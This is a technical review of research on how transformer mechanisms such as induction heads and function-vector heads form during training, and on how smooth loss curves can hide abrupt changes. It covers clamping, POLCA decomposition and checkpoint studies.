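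A clamped curve shows how fast one part forms when the others already work. In an ordinary run, that part may barely change during the plateau, so a developer might not see all three grow steadily before the drop. The group adds that it is unclear how existing internal measurements could have revealed the three subcircuits without intervening in training.

Clamping also showed why the timing of the drop changes with the data. More characters delayed it by making matching harder to learn, and more labels delayed it by making copying harder to learn. When the drop occurs in one training run is therefore a poor guide to when it will occur in a run with different data.

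### Nested steps learned in sequence

*The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning* (Reddy, 2023) studied a similar task with eight labelled items in each sequence and 32 possible labels. Accuracy rose slowly at first, then jumped. During the slow phase, the network learned to choose one of the labels in the sequence at random, which raises the chance of being right from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. The 50% plateau in the two-character task reflects the same strategy.

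Reddy explained the jump with a model that has just three adjustable numbers. One, β, controls how strongly each token attends to the token before it. Another, α, controls how strongly the query attends to the label of the matching item. The last, ξ, describes how well the final classifier turns a label's vector into the right answer. With *N* examples in the sequence,

y = α · e^β / (e^β + N)

z = ξ · (e^y − 1) / (e^y + 2N)

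where *z* is the correct label's advantage over the other labels in the sequence. Scores of this kind, which a softmax turns into probabilities, are called logits, and here each one sits inside the next.

All three numbers start at zero. While α is zero, changing β has no effect on *y*, and while ξ is zero, changing α has no effect on the prediction. Only ξ can begin to grow. With *L* possible labels, the initial slope of the loss with respect to ξ has size

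(L − N) / (L(2N + 1))

or about 0.044 for 32 labels and eight examples. This slope exists because the network can lower its loss by ruling out the 24 labels that are absent from the sequence. As ξ rises, α begins to matter, and then β does. The loss then falls steeply. The two-part model in the previous section has parts that wait for each other, whereas Reddy's model gives them an order and a small early gain that starts the process.

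Setting the number of labels, *L*, equal to the number of examples, *N*, removes the slope, because every label then appears in every sequence and there is nothing to rule out. Reddy trained a simplified network under this condition, with a minimal induction head in place of the full attention layers, from six random starting points. Two runs learned to use the examples, and four drifted slowly into a worse solution. The full network also learned to use the examples reliably only when there were more labels than examples. The slope, an unremarkable early improvement, had therefore been helping to bring about the jump. A monitor that treated it as ordinary progress would have missed the first step of the mechanism's formation.

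The three-number model leaves out random noise and the irrelevant information that attention also collects. Reddy also notes that language models often share weights between their input and output layers, which could align the classifier from the start and make the slow phase unnecessary. The model's three numbers correspond roughly to Singh and colleagues' three subcircuits, although Singh and colleagues describe theirs as a different set. Clamping gives stronger evidence of causation than most of Reddy's internal measurements, which capture only correlations.

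### Several circuits when the network must infer the task

An induction head can only return a label that is already in the prompt. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment where copying fails. It used three tasks, each with its own assignment of labels to 64 classes of item. Each sequence contained four labelled items from one task, followed by a new item to label. The network had to store all three assignments in its weights and use the examples to work out which one applied.

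With one attention head per layer, accuracy rose in three steps, and each had its own circuit:

| Accuracy | What the circuit uses |
|---|---|
| 30–40% | Only the query, so the network guesses which task applies |
| About 75% | The query and the labels in the examples, without the items they belong to |
| 100% | Each item paired with its label |

The group measured the corresponding attention patterns throughout training, and these shifted at the same points as accuracy.

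It may seem odd that labels help without their items. Suppose there are two tasks with no label assignments in common, and that within a task every item has a different label. The query then has two candidate answers, one from each task. If one of the candidates appears in the examples, it belongs to another item under the current task and must be wrong for the query. With *K* items and four examples, this happens with probability 4/(K − 1), so the expected accuracy is

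1/2 + 2/(K − 1)

or 79% for eight items and 56% for 32. Networks restricted to this circuit matched the prediction closely.

By this formula, the circuit would add less than one percentage point with 256 items. In the main experiments, the middle step did disappear from the accuracy curve when the group raised the number of classes to 128 or 256. The group describes the network as skipping the phase, but also says that such a small gain would make the phase unobservable. Accuracy alone can't show whether the circuit never formed or formed but hardly helped.

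The most direct example of a missed signal came from adding a second attention head to each layer. Accuracy then improved smoothly, even though the internal measurements still changed abruptly. One head specialised in the query-only strategy, while the other ended up using the full examples. Around step 30,000, the second head's attention matched the intermediate, labels-only circuit.

Minegishi and colleagues suggest that the same thing could happen in large language models, whose loss usually falls smoothly. They looked for similar patterns in GPT2-XL, a trained 48-layer model, by giving it labelled film reviews. Labels attended to their reviews most strongly in early layers, and the query attended to the labels more in later layers, which matches the order of operations in the small network's final circuit. They examined the model only after training, so these results don't show whether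 the circuit formed suddenly.

### Stages, failed runs and frozen layers

In the tasks described so far, researchers saw steps in the curve first and then worked out what those steps meant. In *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure*, Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe (2025) used a task whose components they could define in advance. They adapted it from Alchemy, a benchmark in which potions change the colour, size, roundness and reward value of stones. DeepMind researchers and others created Alchemy for agents trained by reward, but Saha and colleagues turned it into a prediction task for a transformer with about 2 million parameters.

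Each version of the game, or "chemistry", has eight stones at the corners of a cube, and a potion moves a stone along an edge. The network saw examples from one chemistry and had to predict the result of another move. In the main experiment, the examples left out one pair of opposite potions. That split the cube into two disconnected halves, and the network had to work out how they fitted together. The group broke its accuracy into three factors:

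P(correct) = P(one of the eight stones) × P(right half, given one of the eight) × P(exact stone, given the right half)

The network learned to name one of the eight stones within about 100 epochs (passes through the training data). By about epoch 240 it could identify the exact stone if it had the right half, but it didn't reliably choose the right half until about epoch 320. This order is surprising because choosing a half looks like the easier problem.

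The reward values explain this, because they follow a fixed pattern around the cube and so reveal which stones are neighbours. Two of a stone's three neighbours lie in the wrong half, so the network's choice of half temporarily got worse as it learned to favour neighbours. When the group hid the query stone's reward during testing, the last two stages appeared in the opposite order. Overall accuracy alone would not have shown that one component was declining while another improved.

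The stages also varied across runs and tasks. Saha and colleagues ran each task 54 times, varying the random seed, weight decay and final learning rate. In the main experiment, every run completed the first two stages, but only about 7% completed the third within 1,000 epochs. In another task, the network had to infer the effect of a single potion from examples that used several in a row. Every run succeeded when the examples used two potions, but only about 13% did with five. Some of the failed five-potion runs learned the later stages in reverse order.

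For their main analysis, the group used the run that converged first for each seed, so the epochs given above describe the fastest successful runs. A curve that is flat after the second stage might later jump, or it might stay flat for as long as training continues. These runs differed only in settings that a developer might consider minor.

The group then tested whether the later stages required particular layers to keep changing. They froze one layer at a chosen epoch, continued training the others, and measured how much later each stage occurred than in an unfrozen run. Freezing a transformer layer soon after the first stage caused long delays and often kept the network from learning to choose the right half. Freezing the layer later caused shorter delays. Freezing the token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input, had little effect.

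The shrinking delay suggests that useful changes accumulate in the transformer layers before the next stage is complete, even while accuracy is flat. Freezing doesn't show what those changes are, and Saha and colleagues did not identify the circuits behind the stages.

### In-context learning that fades while the loss improves

A network can also lose an ability during training. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained 12-layer transformers on sequences of eight labelled Omniglot images and a query. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either copy the label from the examples or recall it from its weights. To find out which it was doing, the group tested it on sequences with new labels, 0 and 1, assigned at random, where only a network that used the examples could do better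 than 50%.

Accuracy on this test rose, peaked and then slowly declined, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak, and so found no decline. Most of the new runs lasted 50 million steps. A developer watching only the training loss would have had no reason to suspect that the network was losing its ability to learn from new examples.

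Making the network deeper had no consistent effect. More classes slowed the decline, as did a moderately uneven distribution with some common classes and many rare ones. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, seemed to prevent the decline for as long as the group trained, though too strong a penalty brought it back. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) reports a similar slow decline on a different synthetic classification task. But Reddy saw no decline in his smaller network, and suggested that larger ones might gradually memorise a finite training set.

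*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect in a two-layer network and examined what replaced in-context learning. The new strategy was a hybrid in which the network recalled the label it had learned for the query character, but depended on that label appearing somewhere in the sequence. To compare the two strategies, the researchers swapped the labels of the two examples. A network that copies from the examples then gives the swapped label, while one that relies on memory gives the label it learned. The network mostly followed the swap early in training and ignored it by the end.

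Both strategies used nearly the same second layer. The change came from the first layer, whose heads stopped attending to the previous token and began attending to the current one. When the group put the final second-layer weights into checkpoints from after the initial phase change, the network's behaviour changed little. When they instead froze the first-layer weights at a given checkpoint, its behaviour stopped changing. Someone who checked only the weights of the original induction heads would have missed the switch.

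The hybrid strategy also helped in-context learning to appear. On data that only in-context learning could solve, the network got stuck on a long plateau, but it learned quickly once the researchers gave it second-layer weights from a network that had finished learning the hybrid strategy. They then looked for training data that would make in-context learning last, and found that it persisted when the matching example was exactly the same image as the query. In a 12-layer network trained this way, in-context learning showed no sign of declining by the end of the run.

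How long in-context learning lasts can depend on the variety of the training data. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from *K* Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. With few chains, the network memorised them. With many, it abruptly formed an induction circuit that estimated the probabilities from the sequence itself, so it also worked on new chains. In between, the circuit formed abruptly and later gave way to memorisation, again while the training loss fell. The time it lasted followed

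duration ∝ (K₂ − K)^−2

where K₂ is a threshold above which the circuit appears to be permanent. Halving the distance to the threshold makes the circuit last four times as long. From a short run, nobody could tell a permanent circuit from one that was going to fade. The training loss dropped steeply when the circuit formed but merely continued to improve as the circuit gave way, so a loss monitor could report its arrival and miss its departure.

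These studies explain fading as competition between circuits, but Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, found the same rise and fall in a system that has no circuits. They used kernel regression, which makes predictions by comparing a new input with the training inputs according to a fixed rule. As the amount of data grew, error on the training tasks fell steadily, while error on new tasks fell and then rose. In their explanation, the general solution is a simplified version of the memorising one, so the system passes through it on the way to memorising.

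A fading ability is therefore not enough to show that one mechanism has replaced another. For the transformers, the evidence of replacement comes from changes in the attention patterns and, in the 2025 study, from swapping weights between checkpoints. The kernel results also show what happens as the amount of training data grows, not as a single run progresses, and the curves beyond 50,000 training examples are theoretical predictions. But Turnbull and Simon substantially delayed memorisation in transformers by removing the statistical details that their theory identifies, which suggests that the theory applies to more than kernels.

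### From small networks to language models

Singh and colleagues suggested in 2023 that fading might not have appeared in large language models because text has many rare words, and rare words slow fading. When they replaced the images with token vectors from the LLaMA models to make the data more like language, in-context learning still faded. But the sequences were still lists of items and labels, and the researchers lacked the resources to run the experiment on a large language model.

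A model trained on ordinary text provides a partial parallel. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tracks the 160-million-parameter Pythia model on a test where it must choose between two names to complete a sentence. Early in training, the model's accuracy fell below chance and then recovered. This temporary decline could not be seen in the loss on a fixed sample of text, which fell at every checkpoint measured, from 3.73 nats at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000.

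These experiments cannot establish how often such changes would be visible in a large model. The researchers chose tasks on which small networks show clear stages, and in Minegishi and colleagues' task, a second attention head hid them. The small networks also train only on a few-shot task, so the sudden drop in the two-character task reduced the loss on every prediction by 0.69 nats. In a language model, learning a skill needed on only a few tokens would barely change the average loss.

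## Experiments that split a smooth loss curve into parts

The average loss pools the results for many tokens, and each change in it comes from millions of weights moving at once. Researchers can split the loss by example, plotting it for individual tokens or groups of tokens to see which improve together. They can also split a change in the loss by direction, working out how much of an improvement came from movement along one line in weight space, which has a dimension for every weight.

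Splitting the loss by direction can reveal changes that no grouping of tokens would show. For example, if movement in one direction between two checkpoints lowers the loss on a token by 0.20 nats, while movement in another raises it by 0.15 nats, the token's own loss curve falls by only 0.05 nats.

### Sentence types that change at different times

The simplest approach is to group the examples in advance. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (Michaelov and Arnett, 2025) did this for subject-verb agreement, using Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, each trained from ten random seeds. A model had to prefer "know" to "knows" in sentences such as "The athletes near the bike know", where the nearer noun, "bike", is singular and can lead to the wrong verb form.

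Accuracy averaged over all sentence types barely improved until somewhere between steps 256 and 512, and then rose, gradually in the smaller models. Accuracy on individual types changed earlier and more sharply. At first, the models almost always chose "is", the more common word, over "are". Between about steps 128 and 512, accuracy jumped for plural subjects, except where a singular noun came just before the verb. Over the same period, it fell sharply for singular subjects followed by a plural noun. The models had apparently begun to match the verb to the nearest noun, and the gains and losses partly cancelled in the average.

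The researchers took the groups from the design of the test sentences, so they had few chances to find a pattern by accident. But this approach can only find changes that match groups someone has thought of. Michaelov and Arnett call their analysis exploratory, and they studied the models' behaviour, so the circuits responsible remain unknown.

### An attention structure that forms before grammar improves

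An earlier study, *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023), connected a visible drop in the loss to a structure inside the model. The group trained BERT, a masked language model that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. To measure this structure, the group used attention weights to guess which word each word depends on, then compared the guesses with a standard grammatical analysis. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which only one sentence of each pair is acceptable.

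In all three training runs, the attention structure formed within a short window at the start of a steep drop in the loss. BLiMP accuracy began its own sharp rise only afterwards, while the loss was still dropping. To date these events, the group used the formula

break(f, Δ) = the *t* that maximises [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

where *f* is the measured quantity and Δ is a fixed number of steps. The formula compares the change just after *t* with the change just before it, and so finds the point of greatest acceleration. Other checks supported the claim that the changes were abrupt. They remained abrupt when the group replaced accuracy with graded scores, and when they plotted the results against the distance the weights had travelled instead of the number of steps.

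The group then added a term to the loss that penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically related words. After 100,000 steps, the results were:

| Attention structure | Loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

Suppressing the structure throughout training prevented the usual rise in grammatical ability, which is stronger evidence that the ability depends on the structure than the order of events alone. The group acknowledges that the penalty used to suppress the structure could also have affected something closely related to it. The small benefit of brief suppression faded with longer training.

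Across 25 published BERT runs, however, the strength of the attention structure correlated with neither loss nor BLiMP accuracy. A developer could therefore treat the structure's appearance as a sign that grammatical ability was about to improve, but could not rank finished models by its final strength.

With the attention structure suppressed, the loss curve bent earlier, at around step 6,000, as the model learned another strategy that seems to rely on more distant words. If the researchers removed the penalty only after this transition, the attention structure no longer showed its usual spike.

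The suppressed model is also a likely case of missed signals. After the early bend, its validation loss (loss on text held out from training) fell smoothly. But when Chen and colleagues tested it on passages of different lengths, performance jumped first on the longest passages and then on progressively shorter ones. In the ordinary model, the jumps seemed to happen together, but checkpoints were further apart at that stage and could have hidden a sequence.

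### How POLCA splits the loss by direction

Chen and colleagues knew which structure they were looking for, whereas *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces a method for finding changes that nobody had named in advance. The method, projection-oriented loss change allocation (POLCA), splits the loss by both example and direction.

POLCA first chooses directions in weight space. It uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, which describes how sharply the loss curves in every direction. The Hessian's top eigenvector is the direction of greatest curvature. POLCA computes this direction at a series of checkpoints, each time excluding the directions already chosen, so every new one is perpendicular to the rest. Kangaslahti and colleagues expect these directions to be meaningful because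 the examples' gradients vary strongly along them, which could indicate a distinction the model is learning to make.

The next step allocates changes in loss to the directions. For a token *x* and a direction *b*, the main part of the change between checkpoints *t* and *t* + 1 is

⟨b, ∇L(x; θ_t)⟩ · ⟨b, θ_{t+1} − θ_t⟩

where θ_t stands for the weights at checkpoint *t*. The first factor is the slope of the token's loss along *b*, and the second is how far the weights moved along *b*. If the slope is −2 and the weights move 0.1, the direction receives credit for lowering the loss by 0.2 nats. A smaller term corrects for curvature. Adding up these amounts over training gives the token's projected loss for that direction. A few dozen directions cover only a tiny part of weight space, so a token's projected losses need not add up to its full loss.

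Before clustering tokens, the researchers discard directions along which the average projected loss rises over training, since these probably reflect weights moving back and forth. For each remaining direction, they also discard any token whose projected loss rises. The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN then groups tokens whose projected losses follow similar curves and sets outliers aside. It does this separately for each direction, so a token that depends on several skills can belong to several groups.

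### Finding the carries in three-digit addition

Addition provides a test with a known answer. Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer with 9 million parameters to add pairs of three-digit numbers, and tracked its loss on 5,000 output digits. They chose a new direction every 200 steps of the 10,000-step run, 50 in total.

To add numbers, the model has to learn to produce each digit of the answer and to carry a 1 when the column to the right adds up to ten or more. The thousands, hundreds, tens and units digits have clearly different loss curves, so clustering the exact loss of each token largely recovered the digit positions, but it did not recover carrying. Only 51.4% of the tokens in the purest cluster involved a carry. This is hardly better than a random selection, since 45% of tens digits and 49.5% of hundreds digits receive a carry if the input digits are uniformly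 random.

With POLCA, 97.3% of the tokens in the purest cluster involved a carry. That cluster contained about 74% of the carries, not counting outliers.

The researchers also counted clusters with late hidden breakthroughs, using Chen and colleagues' formula with Δ = 100. A cluster qualified if the average date of its tokens' breaks fell after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off. None of the exact-loss clusters qualified, compared with 35.5% of the POLCA clusters. Several alternatives help to show where these results come from:

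| What the researchers clustered | Purest carry cluster | Share of clusters with late breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Exact loss | 0.514 | 0 |
| Change in exact loss | 0.524 | 0 |
| Loss change credited to individual weights | 0.792 | 0.019 |
| Squared slope along the Hessian directions | 0.664 | 0.284 |
| POLCA without the curvature term | 0.948 | 0.307 |
| POLCA with random directions | 0.902 | 0.031 |
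| POLCA with checkpoints in shuffled order | 0.856 | 0.304 |
| POLCA | 0.973 | 0.355 |

### Grammatical patterns in a Wikipedia model

Kangaslahti and colleagues then trained a three-layer model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tracked its loss on 12,600 tokens. They started with 30 directions and discarded four along which the average loss rose.

Ordinary text has no equivalent of the carry labels, so the researchers described the clusters after finding them. A program tagged the part of speech of each token and of the three before it. A cluster got a simple label if one or two tags covered at least 70% of its tokens at one of these four positions. The researchers refined the label by reading the ten examples nearest the cluster's centre. Of the 26 remaining directions, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple label.

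One cluster contained places where the model had to predict "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause. Another direction separated appositives, noun phrases that rename the noun before them, from similar phrases such as items in a list. As the projected loss rose for one of these two groups, it fell for the other, much like the sentence types in the agreement study. In some clusters, the projected loss changed suddenly while the exact loss fell smoothly. Clustering the exact loss revealed breaks only very early in training, and recovered only the fairly simple skill of completing nouns that span several tokens.

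The labels make these clusters interpretable, but they are weaker evidence than the carry results. The researchers tested random directions only on the addition task, so it is hard to tell how surprising 22 out of 26 is.

### Does POLCA detect breaks or only date them?

The break formula picks the point of greatest acceleration, which every curve has, so it returns a training step whether or not anything sudden happened. On a rising accuracy curve, that step falls near the start of a jump, but on a falling loss curve it falls near the end of a drop, where the curve levels off.

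The exact-loss baseline partly addresses this problem. A loss that decays smoothly bends most at the beginning, so the formula gives it an early date. This explains why none of the exact-loss clusters qualified and shows that the formula doesn't give every curve a late date. But the formula would date a nearly straight, noisy curve at the point where the noise was largest. If that point were equally likely to fall anywhere in a 10,000-step run, it would come after step 1,000 about 90% of the time.

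Averaging the dates within a cluster doesn't solve this. If 85% of the tokens in a cluster had a break at step 100 and the other 15% at step 8,000, the average would be 1,285 and the cluster would qualify. Some of the clusters plotted in the paper bend clearly, but the 35.5% figure is based on late average dates, whatever the shape of the curves. Requiring a minimum break size, or comparing the curves with a smooth fit, would give a better estimate of how many clusters changed suddenly.

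Splitting a curve many ways also creates more opportunities for spurious finds. Clustering the exact loss gives one set of clusters, while POLCA gives up to 50 sets, and the purity score comes from the best cluster in any of them. Luck is still an implausible explanation for the carrying result, even with a search over 50 directions. The minimum cluster size was 150 tokens, and the share of carries in random groups of that size would have a standard deviation of about 0.04. A share of 0.973 is around 12 standard deviations above the expected value.

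Random directions give POLCA a similar number of chances to find a pure cluster, and they produced one with a purity of 0.902. Most of the improvement over exact loss therefore comes from splitting the loss by direction, and using the Hessian to choose the directions adds less. Kangaslahti and colleagues also chose their clustering settings and type of direction because these worked best on the addition task, which probably inflates POLCA's scores there somewhat.

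The late breaks depend much more on the Hessian. Only 3.1% of clusters from random directions had late breaks, so searching many directions isn't enough to produce them. But in a space with more than 9 million dimensions, a random direction captures about one three-thousandth of the distance the weights move, so random directions are a weak test of whether sharply curved directions tend to produce late breaks by themselves.

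The squared slope is more informative. It shows how sensitive a token's loss is to a direction, but not whether the loss went up or down. Clustering it along the Hessian directions still gave late breaks in 28.4% of clusters, which Kangaslahti and colleagues suspect is mostly due to the choice of directions. About 45 of the 50 directions come from checkpoints after step 1,000. These may well capture real learning late in training, but a direction chosen for its sharp curvature at a late checkpoint could also show unusual fluctuations around that time. Shuffling the order of the checkpoints doesn't rule this out, because the directions still come from the same checkpoints. However, the researchers note that a direction's breaks are not directly tied to the step where they computed it.

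POLCA also discards tokens whose projected loss rose, which on average removed 47% of tokens per direction in the addition model and 53% in the Wikipedia model. If a direction raised and lowered losses at random, about half the tokens would be discarded, and the rest would all appear to have improved. Measuring the false-alarm rate would require a training run in which researchers knew that no new skill formed late, and the published comparisons do not include one.

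The addition experiment therefore shows that POLCA can group data by a skill that is not visible in exact loss curves. The evidence that 35.5% of the clusters changed suddenly is weaker. The researchers did not trace any cluster to a circuit in either model, so the results do not establish that a new mechanism formed at the reported times.

### Attempts at larger scale

Kangaslahti and colleagues say POLCA is hard to use on larger models because computing Hessian eigenvectors takes a lot of compute and the method needs frequent checkpoints. They measured the addition model every 20 steps and the Wikipedia model every 200. With fewer checkpoints, the clustering algorithm has less information about the shape of each curve. They suggest that directions requiring less compute would probably work nearly as well, which is true for finding carries. But random directions would be a poor substitute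 in a monitor meant to catch late changes.

Work on larger models in 2026 has split the loss in other ways. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, followed individual tokens in models with up to 6 billion parameters. Their longest run used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 300 billion tokens of text. They fitted an S-curve to each token's loss:

loss(t) ≈ ℓ + D · [1 − σ(λ(t − τ))]

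Here ℓ is the final loss, *D* the size of the drop, τ its midpoint and λ its sharpness, while σ is the standard S-curve from 0 to 1. The researchers could use the distribution of midpoints and a single average shape for the drops to reconstruct how fast the average loss fell. They also trained a model on data weighted towards examples whose tokens it was about to learn, and its validation loss fell 11% faster. The midpoints therefore contain useful information about when a model learns different parts of its data.

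The fitted drops are weaker evidence that the learning was sudden. The middle 80% of a fitted drop takes 4.4/λ units of training, so a small λ describes a gradual decline, but the fit still assigns it a midpoint. Many broad drops could also produce the observed average. Wang, Yang and colleagues show 50 examples with clear, localised drops, but chose them for their strong signal. The same tokens did tend to drop at similar times in three separate runs, so noise is an unlikely explanation. Barez and colleagues describe a similar result from a 2024 study of a million tokens across five runs, in which abrupt rises and falls in individual tokens' losses recurred at consistent points.

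An S-curve fitted to a token's total loss can represent only one main event, even if the token depends on several skills. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) splits the loss more finely, dividing each change exactly into contributions from individual training examples and parameters, whereas POLCA's allocation is approximate. The paper uses this decomposition to study how repeated training examples lead a model to memorise a text.

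Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, started with known concepts instead of searching for unnamed ones. They studied 12 properties of text, such as parts of speech, in Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. For each property, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the property from the model's internal activations. They then measured how much of the loss gradient lay along the directions the probe used, compared with the same number of random directions. They also subtracted the result for a probe trained on random labels. These baselines address the risk that any direction might appear meaningful, but the measure doesn't show that the model relies on the property.

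The researchers also used a stricter rule to exclude small, spurious peaks. In the 410-million-parameter model, the first remaining peak came before the steepest improvement in the probe's performance for 11 of the 12 properties, and at about the same time for the other. But around 45% of the curves had more than one peak. When the researchers dated each event to the point where half of the total signal had accumulated, that point came before the steepest improvement for only four properties, coincided with it for five and came after it for three. Whether the gradient measure would have given an early warning therefore depends heavily on how a developer defines the event.

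## Checkpoint studies of language models trained on text

Some developers publish the checkpoints from a language model's training along with the finished model. Researchers who use them don't have to pay for the training, so they can study how abilities and mechanisms develop in models with billions of parameters trained on ordinary text.

This evidence is mostly correlational because the training has already happened. Singh and colleagues could clamp part of a circuit and retrain their small network. A researcher who has only downloaded checkpoints can switch off a head and measure what that checkpoint loses, but can't find out what made the head form or what the model would have learned without it. When two curves rise together, one change may have caused the other, or both may have a common cause.

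The spacing of checkpoints also limits what these studies can detect. Each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints: the untrained model at step 0, then steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then every thousandth step until training ends at step 143,000. One step processes about 2.1 million tokens, so there is no checkpoint between roughly 1.1 and 2.1 billion tokens, when induction heads are forming. Public checkpoints for other model families begin later in training. Xu (2026) studied two newer open models, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*. Their first public checkpoints come after 2 billion and 20 billion tokens, respectively.

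### Scoring two kinds of attention head

Yin and Steinhardt provide the clearest evidence from checkpoints of a mechanism that forms gradually. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 fully trained models: seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four GPT-2 models, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They used 45 few-shot tasks, such as translating a word from French or classifying a news story by topic.

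The induction score works like the prefix-matching score from the 2022 study. Yin and Steinhardt averaged it over 1,000 sequences, each made of 50 random tokens repeated once. A head that always put all its attention on the correct token would score 1.

The function-vector score measures a head's effect on the answer, wherever the head attends. Suppose the task is to give a word's opposite, and the prompt contains ten examples such as "hot → cold" and "tall → short". The researchers first recorded the head's average output over many prompts like this. They then shuffled the answers, so that "hot" might go with "short", and the examples no longer demonstrated the task. Finally, they ran the model on the shuffled prompts with the head's output replaced by the recorded average. The score is

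P(correct answer | shuffled prompt, output replaced) − P(correct answer | shuffled prompt)

averaged over prompts and tasks. A high score means that the head's output contains enough information about the task to make up for some of the damage to the examples.

Yin and Steinhardt classed the top 2% of heads by induction score as induction heads and the top 2% by function-vector score as function-vector heads. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in both groups, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. The two scores are still correlated. In most models, a typical function-vector head has a higher induction score than 90–95% of all heads, and a typical induction head has a higher function-vector score than 90–95% of all heads. Function-vector heads also tend to be in slightly later layers than induction heads.

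### Removing one kind while keeping the other

To find out which heads few-shot accuracy depends on, the researchers removed between 1% and 20% of a model's heads, starting with the highest-scoring ones. They replaced each removed head's output with its average over the task data, and compared the drop in accuracy with that from removing random heads. They calculated function-vector scores on 26 of the tasks and tested accuracy on the other 19.

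At first, removing either kind of head reduced accuracy more than removing random heads did, and removing function-vector heads had the larger effect. But because the scores are correlated, removing many induction heads also removes heads that help encode the task. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the experiment with what they call exclusion. When removing induction heads, they skipped any head in the top 2% for function-vector score, and when removing function-vector heads, they skipped the top 2% for induction score.

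When heads that were both induction heads and function-vector heads were excluded, removing the remaining induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing the remaining function-vector heads still caused a large drop. In the 70-million-parameter model the two kinds mattered about equally, and the gap widened as models got larger. Earlier work had concentrated on small models and had not separated the two kinds, which helps explain why induction heads had seemed so important.

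The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads. Their score measures how much a head improves few-shot answers, whereas the induction score depends only on attention to random tokens. Testing on separate tasks stops researchers from choosing heads that suit the particular test tasks, but function-vector heads are still selected for the kind of effect that the test measures. This problem doesn't affect the finding about induction heads. If removing many of them harms a large model no more than removing random heads, its few-shot accuracy doesn't depend much on them.

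The same experiment gave the opposite result for token-loss difference, the measure from the 2022 study. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function-vector heads, though the gap was smaller in larger models. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) found the same split in a standard 3-billion-parameter model and in two variants that reuse layers. The variants relied more on induction heads for few-shot tasks than the standard model did, so the relative importance of the two kinds of head depends on architecture as well as size.

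### One sharp rise and one slow one

Yin and Steinhardt then scored the heads of the seven Pythia models at eight checkpoints. The average score of the top induction heads rose sharply around step 1,000 of 143,000, less than 1% of the way through training, and then levelled off or fell slightly. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000, after about 34 billion tokens, and their average score climbed slowly until training ended. The pattern was the same at every model size.

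A monitor that looked for steep rises in these scores would have detected only the induction heads and missed the heads that matter most to the finished model's few-shot accuracy. Tracking few-shot accuracy would not have revealed them either. Accuracy began to rise at about the time the induction heads appeared and kept rising gradually, with no reported bend near step 16,000.

Eight checkpoints are enough to separate two events 15,000 steps apart, but too few to show that the slow rise is smooth. Each function-vector score is also an average over many tasks, so it could rise slowly even if a head learned to encode each task suddenly, at different times. "Gradual" therefore describes only the average score at these checkpoints, and a developer with the same checkpoints would have no finer evidence.

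The score is also hard to compare between models. It was highest in the Pythia models with 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters and very low in Llama 2. It showed no clear trend with model size, although the ablation results did. An alarm threshold chosen for one model could therefore be useless for another.

### Do induction heads turn into function-vector heads?

Yin and Steinhardt found that many heads that ended up with high function-vector scores had high induction scores earlier in training, and that their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. They found no head that shifted from a high function-vector score to a high induction score.

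The first explanation is that induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads. The model would learn the simpler mechanism first, develop the more useful one from it, and then gradually lose the simpler one. This fits the order of events and the one-way change. It would also explain why few-shot accuracy starts to improve so long before function-vector heads appear, since induction heads could produce the early gains. It does not explain the function-vector heads whose induction scores were low throughout training.

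In the second reading, these heads combine induction with some other mechanism. Their induction scores fall because their attention is divided between several functions, but the induction mechanism remains. If the combination were what mattered, function-vector heads with low induction scores should be less important, but removing those heads caused a large drop in accuracy. The researchers prefer the first reading but call both conjectures. They suggest suppressing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still form.

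Şahin and colleagues came close to this test when they trained a 1-billion-parameter model without credit for copying, using a rule that excluded 31.7% of token positions from the loss. After 5,000 steps, the model could repeat a random string with only 13.3% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. Excluding the same number of positions at random left accuracy at 93.5%, so the drop in copying depended on which positions were excluded. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 attention heads suddenly reached a prefix-matching score above 80%. In the altered model, only one head ever did, after a rise that took about 1,800 steps.

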